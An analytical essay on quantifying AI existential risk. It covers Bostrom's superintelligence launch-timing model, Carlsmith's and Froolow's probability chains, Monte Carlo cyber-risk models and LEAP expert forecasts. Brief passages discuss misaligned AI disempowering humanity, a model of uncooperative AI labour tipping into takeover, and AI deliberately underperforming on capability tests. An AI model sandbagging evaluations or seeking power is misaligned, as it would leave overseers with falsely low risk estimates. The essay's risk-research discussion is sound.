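A strategist can use just a low and a high case for the starting risk, but not for the rate of progress. A higher starting risk never shortens the best wait, so the wait for any risk between the two cases falls between their waits. At 10 per cent progress, for example, the best wait rises from zero when the starting risk is 5 per cent to 15.9 years when it is 99 per cent.

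Adding a third case for progress doesn't always reveal the peak either, because its position depends on the starting risk. With a starting risk of 80 per cent, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists waits of 14.3 years at 1 per cent progress and 13.8 years at 10 per cent. The formula gives 20 years at 2.5 per cent, but a reader of the table could easily assume that the wait is about 14 years throughout this range. With a starting risk of 95 per cent, the wait peaks at about 32 years, at only 0.6 per cent progress. The table hides part of this peak because of a misprint at 1 per cent progress, where it gives a wait of 14.3 years and a reader who recalculated it found 31.4.

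The slow extreme favours an immediate launch only if launching now is better than never launching, which depends on how people value the future. In the basic model, launching now is better whenever the starting risk is below 97 per cent. If people discount future life-years by 3 per cent a year, that limit drops to 44 per cent. A starting risk of 50 per cent is then too high for an immediate launch, and the best wait at 1 per cent progress becomes 29 years. The best launch times at the two extremes are now very different, so a strategist would at least have a reason to look more closely. But if life after launch is also twice as good as life today, the limit rises to 72 per cent and the slow case again favours launching at once.

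### Choosing a date without knowing the rate

Suppose the government must commit to a launch date before it knows how fast safety research will go. If rate rᵢ has probability wᵢ, the best date satisfies

p₀ Σ wᵢ(m₀ + rᵢ) e^(−rᵢt) = m₀ − m₁

With a starting risk of 50 per cent and equal odds that the rate of progress is 1 or 99 per cent, the best wait is about 0.9 years. Adding a middle rate of 10 per cent, with probabilities of 30, 40 and 30 per cent for the three rates, lengthens the best wait to 2.9 years. Averaging the best waits for each of the three rates would be a mistake, and would give 4.0 years. Climate economists make the same kind of mistake when they average the best policies for separate worlds.

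As a further check, the table's last row uses a continuous belief, in which r is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale between its values for 1 and 99 per cent progress. These illustrative calculations use Bostrom's formula but do not appear in the paper. The last two columns show the share of expected life-years that the government loses by using each date if the three-case belief or the continuous belief, respectively, is correct.

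| Belief used to choose the date | Wait | Loss if three cases are right | Loss if continuous belief is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99%, equal odds | 0.9 years | 0.9% | 8.3% |
| 10% for certain | 9.4 years | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| 1%, 10% or 99% | 2.9 years | 0 | 0.6% |
| Continuous | 4.1 years | 0.2% | 0 |

The middle case is essential but misleading on its own. A government certain of 10 per cent progress waits 9.4 years. That is far too long if there is a good chance that progress is fast enough to make the wait unnecessary or so slow that waiting achieves little. Using all three cases together gives an answer close to the continuous one.

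### A large change in advice at a small cost

Adding the middle case triples the wait before launch, but a government that ignored that case would lose only about 1 per cent of expected life-years in the three-case world. Its launch would have a 33 per cent risk of extinction instead of 29 per cent.

The loss is small because people also die during the wait. In the model, 4.7 per cent of the people alive today die of ordinary causes during the two extra years. The lower risk at launch barely compensates for those deaths, so a person's chance of living through a successful launch rises only from 65.3 to 65.8 per cent. Near the best date, the benefits and harms of waiting almost cancel, so moving the date by a year or two either way has little effect on the total. Extending the wait from 0.9 to 1.5 years already recovers almost two-thirds of the lost life-years.

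Errors in the date can still matter. Under the continuous belief, launching after 0.9 years loses 8 per cent of expected life-years, because much of the probability is on rates such as 30 or 50 per cent a year, at which the second and third years of waiting remove a lot of risk. Neither the two-case nor the three-case belief includes those rates.

How the loss is measured matters even more. In Bostrom's model, a death from cancer while waiting counts the same as a death in a failed launch. Anyone who also cares whether humanity survives would see four percentage points of extinction risk as a serious loss, even if life-years hardly changed.

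In this model, launching superintelligence about a decade later than the life-years standard recommends can cut the risk of extinction by two-thirds while reducing existing people's life expectancy relatively little. With a starting risk of 20 per cent and 10 per cent progress, the best wait by that standard is eight months, and life expectancy is 1,120 years. A reader commenting on the paper calculated how long people would wait if they were willing to give up a tenth of that for the sake of future generations. The answer was 11 years, which would leave them a life expectancy of 1,008 years. By the formula, the risk at launch would fall from 19 to about 6 per cent.

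### Pauses that end where a stage ends

Safety progress is unlikely to be constant, so Bostrom also models it in stages. Once developers have built artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI with broadly human-level abilities), researchers can study the real system instead of only its predecessors, and can use it to help with safety work. Bostrom therefore assumes an initial burst of progress that cuts the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for 0.3 years, followed by a year at 25 per cent, five years at 5 or 10 per cent, and then 2 per cent a year indefinitely. This version also includes discounting, a better quality of life after launch and some risk aversion.

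*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best pause after AGI for 56 combinations of eight scenarios and seven starting risks. In 12 of them, the best choice is to launch immediately. In 32 of the other 44, the best pause is 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years, exactly when one stage ends and the next begins. Similarly, in the plans for safety work, the best-looking delay always matched the difficulty of one of the cases. If progress slows smoothly, the best pause would also change smoothly instead of clustering at these times. Bostrom's advice not to fixate on specific numbers applies particularly to these pause lengths.

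The general advice to pause late doesn't depend on where the stages end. Bostrom sums it up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing AGI quickly and then taking time before deploying it fully. For example, suppose AGI is five years away, safety progress until then is 5 per cent a year and the starting risk is 50 per cent. If developers could speed up as much as they liked, the best plan in the model would be to skip the five years and then pause for 1.3 years with the finished system.

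*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives two reasons why a later pause may be more useful. Stronger models can make safety research more productive, and less development remains that could make the resulting knowledge outdated. But an early pause protects more of the development that follows, so the best timing depends on how strong these effects are.

Estimates of how much a pause would achieve are guesses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) assumes that a 12-month pause would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent, a cut of 47 per cent. In Bostrom's model, the first year of a pause cuts the risk by 43 per cent. The similarity is mildly reassuring, but both figures are judgements about research that nobody has yet done. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, varying the assumed effect of the pause changed the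 estimated productivity of safety research by a factor of two.

### What one passed test reveals

So far the government has known the starting risk. In the paper's most elaborate model it doesn't, but it can learn about the risk from tests. When AGI first exists, the risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent. A system with risk q fails a test with probability q. The government updates its beliefs after every test result, and at each point it can launch or keep working. Bostrom works backwards from the end of the period to find the best policy, which makes the launch date depend on the test results.

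The average risk before any test is 50 per cent. If the system passes one, each level's new probability is proportional to its chance of passing. With μ for the mean risk before the test and σ² for its variance,

mean risk after a pass = E[q(1 − q)] / E[1 − q] = μ − σ² / (1 − μ)

The variance of Bostrom's seven risk levels is 0.152, so a single pass lowers the mean risk from 50 to 19.6 per cent. If the only levels were 1 and 99 per cent, the variance would be 0.240 and a single pass would lower the mean risk to 2 per cent. A system with a 99 per cent risk almost never passes, so one result would identify a system's risk level with near certainty.

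If every risk level from 0 to 100 per cent were instead equally likely, the variance would be 0.083 and a pass would lower the mean only to 33 per cent. Many moderately dangerous systems pass such a test, but a belief with only two extreme levels gives them zero probability.

The difference has a large effect on the launch date. The next table uses the basic model with 10 per cent progress a year and assumes that the government can run only one test, at the start. Without the test, the best wait is 9.4 years and life expectancy is 910 years. These calculations are also illustrative.

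| Belief before the test | Mean risk after a pass | Further wait after a pass | Life expectancy gained from the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 2% | 0 | 167 years |
| Bostrom's seven levels | 19.6% | 6 months | 62 years |
| Anything from 0 to 100% | 33% | 5.5 years | 15 years |

The test is identical in all three rows. With only two extreme levels, it appears 11 times as valuable as with the even spread, and after a pass, a government would launch immediately instead of waiting more than five years. With the seven levels, it appears four times as valuable as with the even spread. Four of the seven lie within five percentage points of 0 or 100 per cent, so 57 per cent of the probability falls there, compared with 10 per cent under an even spread. Bostrom took the seven levels from the columns of earlier tables, where they served as examples covering the whole range. Giving them equal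 probabilities amounts to assuming that the system is probably either very safe or very dangerous.

A test's apparent value depends on the variance of the cases, so having few cases does not by itself inflate that value. The variance is too high when cases are placed at the extremes and too low when they are bracket means. Splitting the even spread into two halves and representing them by 25 and 75 per cent would leave a mean risk of 37.5 per cent after a pass, which makes the test look slightly less informative than it is.

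Bostrom's full model narrows the gap somewhat, because the first test takes place only after safety work has cut the risk by 20 per cent, which takes about ten weeks in the fastest stage. The system that started at 99 per cent then has a risk of 79 per cent and passes about a fifth of the time. The mean risk after a pass is 24 per cent with the seven levels, 14 per cent with only the two extremes, and 31 per cent with an even spread.

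Testing doesn't have a consistent effect on the length of the wait either. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares the best policy with tests to the best fixed pause without them. When AGI is already available and progress in the third stage is 5 per cent a year, tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to 5.05 years and reduce the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. When progress in that stage is 10 per cent a year, tests shorten the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent. By the model's measure, tests help in both scenarios, because the government launches sooner when the results are good and waits longer when they are bad.

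In all eight scenarios, tests increase expected utility by 0.06 to 3.6 per cent. Bostrom attributes these small gains partly to the assumption that tests are infrequent and not very sensitive, and notes that real tests could also guide research. The extreme levels, however, lower the gains, so a more even spread of beliefs would probably make the gains from the same tests even smaller.

### Objections and replies

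Most criticism of the paper concerns its ethical standard. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position Haggstrom finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Commenters objected that people alive today care about more than their own life-years, and also want their children to be happy and humanity to continue. One argued that if earlier generations had followed the same reasoning, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct.

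Bostrom replied that the person-affecting standard is not the one he would endorse all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more plausible view and thinks it is useful to work out each part's implications separately, as he had done for future generations in earlier papers. He also pointed out that wanting to protect one's children favours a later launch, while wanting to save one's parents favours an earlier one. The critics were not satisfied, because some of the paper's conclusions, including the comparison with surgery, appear without a reminder that they depend on the person-affecting standard.

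The critics have a strong point about how readers may use the results. A conclusion that holds only if future people count for nothing cannot settle when a government should launch superintelligence, and in the reader's calculation above, even a modest concern for future generations can add a decade to the wait. Bostrom does warn that the analysis alone does not support any particular policy, and that a badly run pause could make matters worse, for example by moving development to less cautious countries or becoming a permanent ban.

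Other commenters thought the model left out important outcomes. An AI controlled by a few powerful people might inflict fates worse than death on everyone else, and even a successful launch might extend only the lives of the rich. Either possibility would make an early launch less attractive than it looks from the model's life-year estimates.

Commenters also objected that people might live much longer without superintelligence, and suggested research on ageing and cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later). The paper does consider a case where the death rate before launch falls to the level expected afterwards. In the scenario with AGI already available and slower progress, this lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years at a starting risk of 50 per cent, and from 6.3 to 24.7 years at 95 per cent. One commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how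 likely such a breakthrough in longevity is, although he models the rate of safety progress in great detail.

Bostrom agreed that advances in longevity medicine or cryonics would justify a longer wait. But he noted that few people sign up for cryonics and that ageing research has been slow, though AI might speed it up before anyone builds superintelligence. He also argued that even if people aged more slowly, waiting would leave them exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other disasters.

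Suppose that medical progress without superintelligence doubled remaining life expectancy from 40 to 80 years, with the starting risk still at 50 per cent. Under the basic formula, the best choice at 1 per cent safety progress would still be to launch at once. At 10 per cent, the best wait would rise from 9.4 to 15.3 years, but at 99 per cent it would rise only from 1.0 to 1.1 years. A strategist who tested only slow and fast safety progress would therefore conclude that longer lives made almost no difference to the launch date.

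## A chain of probabilities: from one estimate per step to a distribution of risk

Bostrom's launch model requires a figure for the risk of catastrophe. Analysts often get one by splitting a catastrophe into steps, estimating how likely each step is once the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying the estimates. Using one number per step is the extreme form of discretization. Replacing each number with a distribution does not change the total risk if the steps are independent, but it can change what people should do about that risk.

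### Two versions of one chain

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used a chain of probabilities to estimate the chance that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He considered AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks such as strategy or research, make plans, and understand what gaining power would involve. For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), a health economist writing as Froolow asked readers of three online forums to estimate the probabilities in a similar chain. Froolow's questions assumed such AI would be invented, set no deadline, and separated AI that escapes human control from AI that someone orders to do harm.

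| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Froolow's respondents, average |
|---|---|---|
| People can build the AI by 2070 | 65% | Taken for granted |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 97.2% |
| Aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI that still looks attractive to use | 40% | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately orders the AI to cause a catastrophe | Not included | 62.5% |
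| Deployed AI does great damage (Carlsmith) or gains the power to (Froolow) | 65% | 85.1% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity loses power for good | 40% | 57.0% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 87.2% |
| All steps together | 5.1% | 18.7% |

Carlsmith treated his estimates as rough. When he entered low and high estimates for every step, the product ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. By May 2022 he put the risk above 10 per cent, but he didn't publish new figures for the steps. Small changes to them could explain the increase, because raising each of the first five by 15 per cent (from 40 to 46 per cent, for example) doubles the product.

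He also warned that people may fail to imagine that the earlier steps have happened, and so treat the steps as less closely linked than they are. People may also hesitate to give any step a very high probability, in which case each extra step lowers the final probability. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three steps and again got about 5 per cent, but he had tried to keep his probabilities consistent across the versions.

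### Drawing answers at random

Froolow borrowed a method from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), in which Sandberg, Drexler and Ord asked why people see no sign of alien civilisations when plausible estimates imply many. They repeatedly drew each factor in the calculation at random from the published estimates, and argued that the average number of civilisations was the wrong thing to look at. Scott Alexander illustrates this with a coin toss that decides between 10 billion civilisations and none. The average is 5 billion, but an empty sky would be unsurprising because it has a 50% chance of happening.

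Froolow's survey had 42 respondents, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. For each simulated world, Froolow picked one respondent's answer to each question at random and multiplied the six answers together. About half of the 5,000 simulated worlds had a risk below 3 per cent, and about 5 per cent had a risk of 50 per cent or more. The geometric mean of the simulated risks was 1.6 per cent, whereas multiplying the average answers gave 18.7 per cent. Froolow concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world and that people who worry about AI have been overestimating the danger.

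The low-risk worlds are common because a single low answer makes the whole product low. Four answers of 60 per cent and one of 10 per cent multiply to 1.3 per cent, and a final answer of 100 per cent leaves the product unchanged. Froolow thought that people who estimate risk intuitively expect high and low answers to cancel out, as they would in a sum.

### Why the expected risk stays the same

Let P₁ to P₆ be the uncertain probabilities of the six steps and R their product, the overall risk. If the six are independent,

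E[R] = E[P₁] × E[P₂] × … × E[P₆]

so anyone who multiplies the six means already has the right expected risk, however uncertain each step is.

For illustration, suppose that each of the six steps is equally likely to have a probability of 30 or 90 per cent, an average of 60 per cent. The product of the six averages is 4.7 per cent. Of the 64 equally likely combinations, 42 have a risk below 2 per cent. But one has a risk of 53 per cent and six have a risk of 18 per cent, and these raise the mean to 4.7 per cent, the same as the product of the averages. Froolow is right that most worlds are safer than the average suggests, but wrong to infer from this that people have overestimated the expected risk.

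The method had more effect on the Fermi paradox because the chance of being alone is a sharply curved function of the expected number of civilisations, N. If civilisations arise independently, the chance that there are none is about e⁻ᴺ. In the coin-toss example this chance averages 50 per cent, but putting the average N of 5 billion into the formula gives practically zero. The chance of an AI catastrophe is R itself, so the overall chance depends only on the mean of R.

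The 1.6 per cent comes from a different average, the geometric mean of odds. Froolow converted each probability p into odds of p/(1 − p), averaged the logarithms of the odds, and converted the result back into a probability. Answers near 0 or 100 per cent influence this average more than they influence the ordinary mean. For answers of 50, 99 and 99.99 per cent, the ordinary mean is 83 per cent and the geometric mean of odds is 99 per cent. The geometric mean of odds is therefore higher than the ordinary mean for steps with many answers near 100 per cent, and lower for overall risk when many of the estimates are near zero.

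The next table shows what Froolow's survey gives under different methods, using figures from the essay and from Froolow's replies to comments.

| Method | Risk |
|---|---|
| Average each step by geometric mean of odds, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Average each step by ordinary mean, then multiply | 9.7% |
| Mix respondents' answers, ordinary mean of the simulated risks | 9.6% |
| Mix respondents' answers, geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |
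| Multiply each respondent's own answers, ordinary mean | 17.3% |
| Multiply each respondent's own answers, geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |

With ordinary means throughout, the simulation changes almost nothing, as the formula predicts. The drop from 18.7 to 1.6 per cent appears only because Froolow applied the geometric mean to the steps in one calculation and to the final risks in the other. Froolow acknowledged in a reply that the 18.7 per cent calculation changed method halfway through. Another reader pointed out that 7.6 per cent of the simulated worlds had a risk above 35 per cent. Those worlds alone add at least 2.7 percentage points, so the expected risk cannot be as low as 1.6 per cent.

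### Answers that belong together

Mixing the answers does reduce the expected risk in another way, because it removes any correlation between them. For two steps,

E[P₁P₂] = E[P₁] × E[P₂] + Cov(P₁, P₂)

where the covariance is positive if people who give a high answer to one question tend to give a high answer to the other.

A commenter imagined two experts, one who gives every step a probability of 10 per cent and another who gives every step 99 per cent. Their estimates of the overall risk are one in a million and 94 per cent, which average 47 per cent. If an analyst instead builds new chains by drawing each step's probability from either expert at random, the average risk falls to 2.6 per cent. Most of those chains combine the optimist's view of some steps with the pessimist's view of others, a position that neither expert holds.

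In Froolow's survey, the mean risk is 17.3 per cent if each respondent's answers are kept together and 9.6 per cent if answers from different respondents are mixed. Missing answers may account for a little of this difference. Froolow found few strong correlations in the data and thought that the change in the geometric mean, from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent, was too small to undermine the argument. But the geometric mean is a poor way to detect the effect of correlation, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and the average of a sum is the same whether or not its parts are correlated. Averaging log-odds has nearly the same flaw when risks are small.

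Keeping each person's answers together seems the better default, even though some of the correlation might come from temperament, with pessimists giving pessimistic answers to every question. If an optimist is wrong about whether alignment is easy, we should also trust that person less about whether people could contain a misaligned AI.

The geometric mean also depends heavily on a few respondents. Only ten of the 42 gave any step a probability below 10 per cent. When Froolow followed another commenter's suggestion to drop the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the geometric mean rose from 1.6 to about 7 per cent.

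### Which average to act on

Froolow chose the geometric mean of odds, which pooled forecasts better than the ordinary mean in two large tests that commenters cited. Several commenters agreed that it is a sensible default when similarly informed people forecast the same event. It is less suitable when the estimates correspond to different ways the world could be.

One commenter illustrated this with two coins. The first is fair, and the second lands heads either 2 or 98 per cent of the time, with equal probability. A player wins if both land heads, so the chance of winning is either 1 or 49 per cent. The ordinary mean, 25 per cent, is the true chance. The geometric mean of odds is about 9 per cent. Someone who relied on that figure would refuse a bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss, even though it gains $5 on average.

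The same commenter suggested combining experts' estimates of each step with the geometric mean, then working with full distributions, and finally acting on the ordinary mean of the result. Froolow replied that either average captures only part of the distribution, and only weakly preferred the geometric mean. In Froolow's analogy, the average person has slightly fewer than two legs, but a shop that stocked trousers for the average customer would sell none. An average can mislead a shop that is able to offer different customers different trousers. But a government that must choose one policy without knowing the risk has to make the same choice for every possible world, so the ordinary mean is the right number for it to use.

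### One route or many

Several critics thought the structure of the chain mattered more than the choice of average. Carlsmith's chain has one route to catastrophe, which is avoided if any step does not happen. Nate Soares has argued for the reverse, that catastrophe is the default and several things must go right to prevent it. Suppose survival needs six things, each with a probability that is equally likely to be 30 or 90 per cent. In the same simulation, about two-thirds of worlds would then have a risk above 98 per cent. One commenter expected a chain like Soares' to produce far higher estimates than Froolow's, but thought those estimates would be just as biased.

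Extra routes also raise the total. If there are several independent routes with risks R₁, R₂ and so on, then

total risk = 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)…

and three routes at 5 per cent each make 14 per cent. Carlsmith himself called his estimate a lower bound, because AI could disempower humanity without every one of his premises being true. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that multiplying general factors such as capability, autonomy and access for every kind of catastrophe obscures differences between the mechanisms. It adds a separate term for outcomes that need no sudden catastrophe, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human control.

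*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* rebuilt Carlsmith's chain in modelling software and called for explicit distributions wherever uncertainty and stakes are high. People who discussed the model considered Carlsmith's structure biased towards optimism but, according to the paper, rejected replacing it with an equally one-sided pessimistic one.

Froolow answered that a search of online AI risk forums had found only one chain with numbers, Carlsmith's, and ten reviewers' figures for the same steps. Merging some steps to shorten the chain to four barely changed the geometric mean, but it made very low-risk worlds less common. Froolow accepted that structure needed its own analysis and narrowed the essay's claims to one kind of catastrophe.

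A follow-up essay by Froolow tested one structural assumption, that timing doesn't matter. It replaced the chain with a race between an AI catastrophe, a solution to alignment, and other disasters such as nuclear war. The median respondent expected catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and a solution in 2060. A planner who used only these medians would fix the gap between the two dates and always have the solution arriving too late, but about a fifth of respondents expected the solution first. Letting the dates vary reduced the risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe from 9.8 to 6.7 per cent, partly because some other disaster sometimes came first. Unlike the simulation in the first essay, this change lowered the expected risk.

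### What the distribution does change

A spread of possible risks becomes valuable when people can find out which risk they face before they act. Suppose one government faces a known risk of 19 per cent. Another has an 80 per cent chance of facing a 1 per cent risk and a 20 per cent chance of facing a 91 per cent risk, which also averages 19 per cent. A safety measure would halve the risk but do harm equivalent to 5 percentage points of risk, so it is worth adopting only if the risk exceeds 10 per cent.

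| What the government does | Gain if the risk is known to be 19% | Gain if the risk is 1% or 91% |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts the measure without learning more | 4.5 points | 4.5 points |
| Learns the risk, then decides | 4.5 points | 8.1 points |

If the second government learns that its risk is 91 per cent, the measure gains it 45.5 points and does 5 points of harm, a net gain of 40.5. That happens a fifth of the time, so the average gain is 0.2 × 40.5, or 8.1 points. If it learns that its risk is 1 per cent, which happens the other four-fifths of the time, it avoids a measure that would have done 4.5 points of net harm. It should therefore be willing to give up as much as 0.8 × 4.5, or 3.6 points, for the answer, whereas the first government should give up nothing.

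With R in percentage points, the gain from deciding after learning is

E[max(0, R/2 − 5)]

The function inside the brackets is flat up to a risk of 10 per cent and rises after that. This bend makes the spread valuable. If the two possible risks were 12 and 26 per cent, they would still average 19 per cent, but the measure would be worthwhile in both cases, so learning the true risk would add nothing.

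Learning can also make a measure worthwhile when adopting it everywhere would not be. In the six-step example with a mean risk of 4.7 per cent, adopting the same measure in all 64 combinations would save 2.3 points and cost 5. A government that could identify the seven most dangerous combinations would adopt it only in those, for an average gain of 0.7 points.

Imperfect evidence can still help. If a study identified the right world 90 per cent of the time, the second government would gain 6.9 points. Below about 69 per cent accuracy, the government would do just as well to ignore the study and adopt the measure anyway. Safety tests like those in Bostrom's model are one source of such evidence.

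The distribution also matters if humanity has to take the same risk more than once. Froolow listed as a weakness that Carlsmith's chain covers only one dangerous AI, even though containing one doesn't guarantee containing the next. Two independent exposures to a known risk of 19 per cent give a total risk of 34 per cent. If the risk is instead either 1 or 91 per cent, averages 19 per cent and stays the same both times, the total is only 21 per cent. Surviving the first exposure, like passing a safety test, is evidence that the risk is the lower one, so the estimated risk of the second exposure falls to 3 per cent.

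The criticism of the 1.6 per cent figure therefore doesn't undermine Froolow's main advice to funders, which is to spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low. The most informative question in the survey was whether people could contain a misaligned AI. Self-described experts also differed most from everyone else on this question. They put the chance that such an AI would go on to disempower humanity at 76 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for all respondents.

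But a spread of survey answers may not correspond to a set of possible worlds that research could tell apart. A commenter noted that a 10 per cent risk could mean even odds that the risk is 9.9 or 10.1 per cent, or a one-in-ten chance that it is 99.1 per cent and a nine-in-ten chance that it is 0.1 per cent. The expected risk is the same in both cases, but research is worth far more in the second, provided there is a fact to discover. Respondents might also disagree about something that policy can change. For example, they might disagree about whether alignment will be hard because they disagree about whether careless developers will have access to advanced AI. A government might then do better to restrict access than to study the question.

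### Models that keep the distributions

Modellers now often carry a distribution through every step, at least for risks narrower than the loss of human control. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, start with cyberattacks that use AI. They multiply the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the probability of each stage of an attack, and the damage. For each quantity, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. The researchers turn each set of answers into a smooth distribution and run a Monte Carlo simulation. The output is a claim of the form "an X per cent chance of more than $Y in damage a year", which a regulator can compare with a limit.

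Murray and colleagues draw all the inputs for each simulation from a single expert, to preserve the correlation that Froolow's mixing removed. They also use the distributions to decide what to study next, by finding the inputs whose uncertainty most raises the upper end of the estimated risk.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked events, with a probability distribution for each event to avoid the false precision of single estimates. In EleutherAI's model of how much AI labour becomes uncooperative, the uncooperative share ends at about 25 per cent on the central path, but EleutherAI warns that small changes change the outcome to a full takeover. A planner who saw only the central path would prepare for a serious but limited problem.

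A distribution for each step does not capture how the steps depend on one another. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion paper to Murray's, links each stage of an attack only to the one before. That is enough to calculate the overall chance of success, but not how success at one stage changes the odds at any other. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) cautions that a common commercial method for valuing cyber risk often assumes thin tails and independent factors, which can understate the largest losses. Murray and colleagues concede that their experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average outcome, not the full variety of outcomes, so they advise modelling extreme losses separately.

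The inputs are also slow to produce and hard to check. A single risk model can take scarce experts up to a month of part-time work. The workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) left open whether even skilled forecasters can usefully estimate how much an AI's abilities help with one step of a cyberattack. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) considered step-by-step modelling for loss of control but instead studied how the people and organisations around an AI system supervise it.

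The most important correlation may come from the tests that supply the evidence. Murray and colleagues' estimates assume that tests measure an AI's abilities accurately. If testers don't try hard enough, or the AI deliberately underperforms, the estimates will be too low in every scenario at once. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility, if included, would matter more than any other input. Estimating each distribution more carefully would not reveal the problem.

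## Expert surveys with slow, moderate and rapid scenarios

In many surveys, AI experts estimate the likelihood of a few predefined scenarios, whereas Murray's cybersecurity experts could set their own ranges. One example is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It surveys computer scientists, economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have a record of exceptionally accurate forecasts, every month over three years. Its forecasts of economic growth, disease and catastrophe now use the same three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030.

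### What the scenarios contain

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, give the full definitions, which the table condenses.

| Area | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Good literature reviews, few novel solutions | Automated labs quickly improve solar cells or fusion parts | Years of research take months or days |
| Freelance software | About half of eight-hour jobs | Almost all jobs of up to five days | Better than any human freelancer |
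| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that need only normal editing | Novels of Pulitzer Prize quality |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher slowly in some homes | Do it at human speed in any US home | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |

The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not people use it. A capability counts only if AI is about as reliable as a professional and costs no more than the professional's salary.

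Respondents choose the scenario that best matches their expectations overall, because progress may be fast in one area and slow in another. An expert who expects AI to be excellent at mathematics but poor at controlling robots has to choose one scenario to cover both, although a strategist worried about AI automating its own development mainly needs to know about the mathematics.

### Votes and probabilities

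Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked people to imagine a panel of experts looking back from the end of 2030. Respondents gave the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice. The table shows the average answers.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
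| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

AI specialists also thought the rapid scenario least likely, but they disagreed widely about the slow one. A quarter of them gave it a probability of 16.5 per cent or less, and another quarter gave it 60 per cent or more. The researchers invited 4,866 experts and ended up with 121, so the respondents may not be typical, although reweighting the economists by experience and region made little difference.

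The first LEAP survey, in June 2025, instead asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. The experts' average answers were 29.8 per cent for slow, 47.9 for moderate and 22.3 for rapid. The institute at first reported such answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025) objected that a candidate expected to get 55 per cent of the vote may have a far higher than 55 per cent chance of winning. The institute then corrected its wording.

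Asking for the probability of the panel's most common choice removes that confusion, but the answer still depends on how far respondents trust the panel. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, gives the example of someone who sees a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. This person thinks the panel would choose "rapid" 90 per cent of the time if progress were rapid and 20 per cent of the time if it were not. The chance of a "rapid" verdict is then

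0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 36 per cent

The institute asks about a panel because it can check those answers in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress really was rapid. titotal accepts this reason but would also ask people directly what they believe, which seems right for anyone who wants to use the answers in a decision.

Karger and colleagues also told their respondents the averages from the first survey before asking for their forecasts. The economists gave moderate progress 47.4 per cent, almost identical to the 47.9 per cent in the first survey. They may have agreed with the panel anyway, but because they had seen its averages, the second survey isn't independent confirmation of the first.

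Critics of the scenarios complained that even "slow" requires a lot of progress and that respondents could not answer "none of these". A LEAP researcher replied on the forum that "slow" is still the best match for a world with less progress, and that a longer list would tire respondents and produce worse answers. Some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, while the post's author thought that scenario was close to human-level AI, so people interpreted the same description differently. The researcher also said the question was never meant to cover extreme possibilities. This seriously limits its use for AI strategy, because "rapid" includes both AI that is slightly better than the best professionals and superintelligence, and a plan that copes with the former may be useless against the latter.

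### What the scenarios predict

In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists what would happen if AI progress were slow or rapid. The risk figures come from its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and the health figures from its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. A catastrophe here means more than 10 per cent of people dying within five years because of AI.

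| Median expert forecast | Slow | Rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

Rapid progress brings both the greatest danger and the greatest benefits, so a government cannot decide whether to slow AI down just by knowing how likely rapid progress is.

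The institute's summary has no catastrophe figure for the moderate scenario, which holds almost half the probability. If the moderate risk by 2100 is somewhere between 2 and 10 per cent, then with the economists' weights the overall risk is

0.386 × 2 + 0.474 × (2 to 10) + 0.140 × 10 = 3.1 to 6.9 per cent
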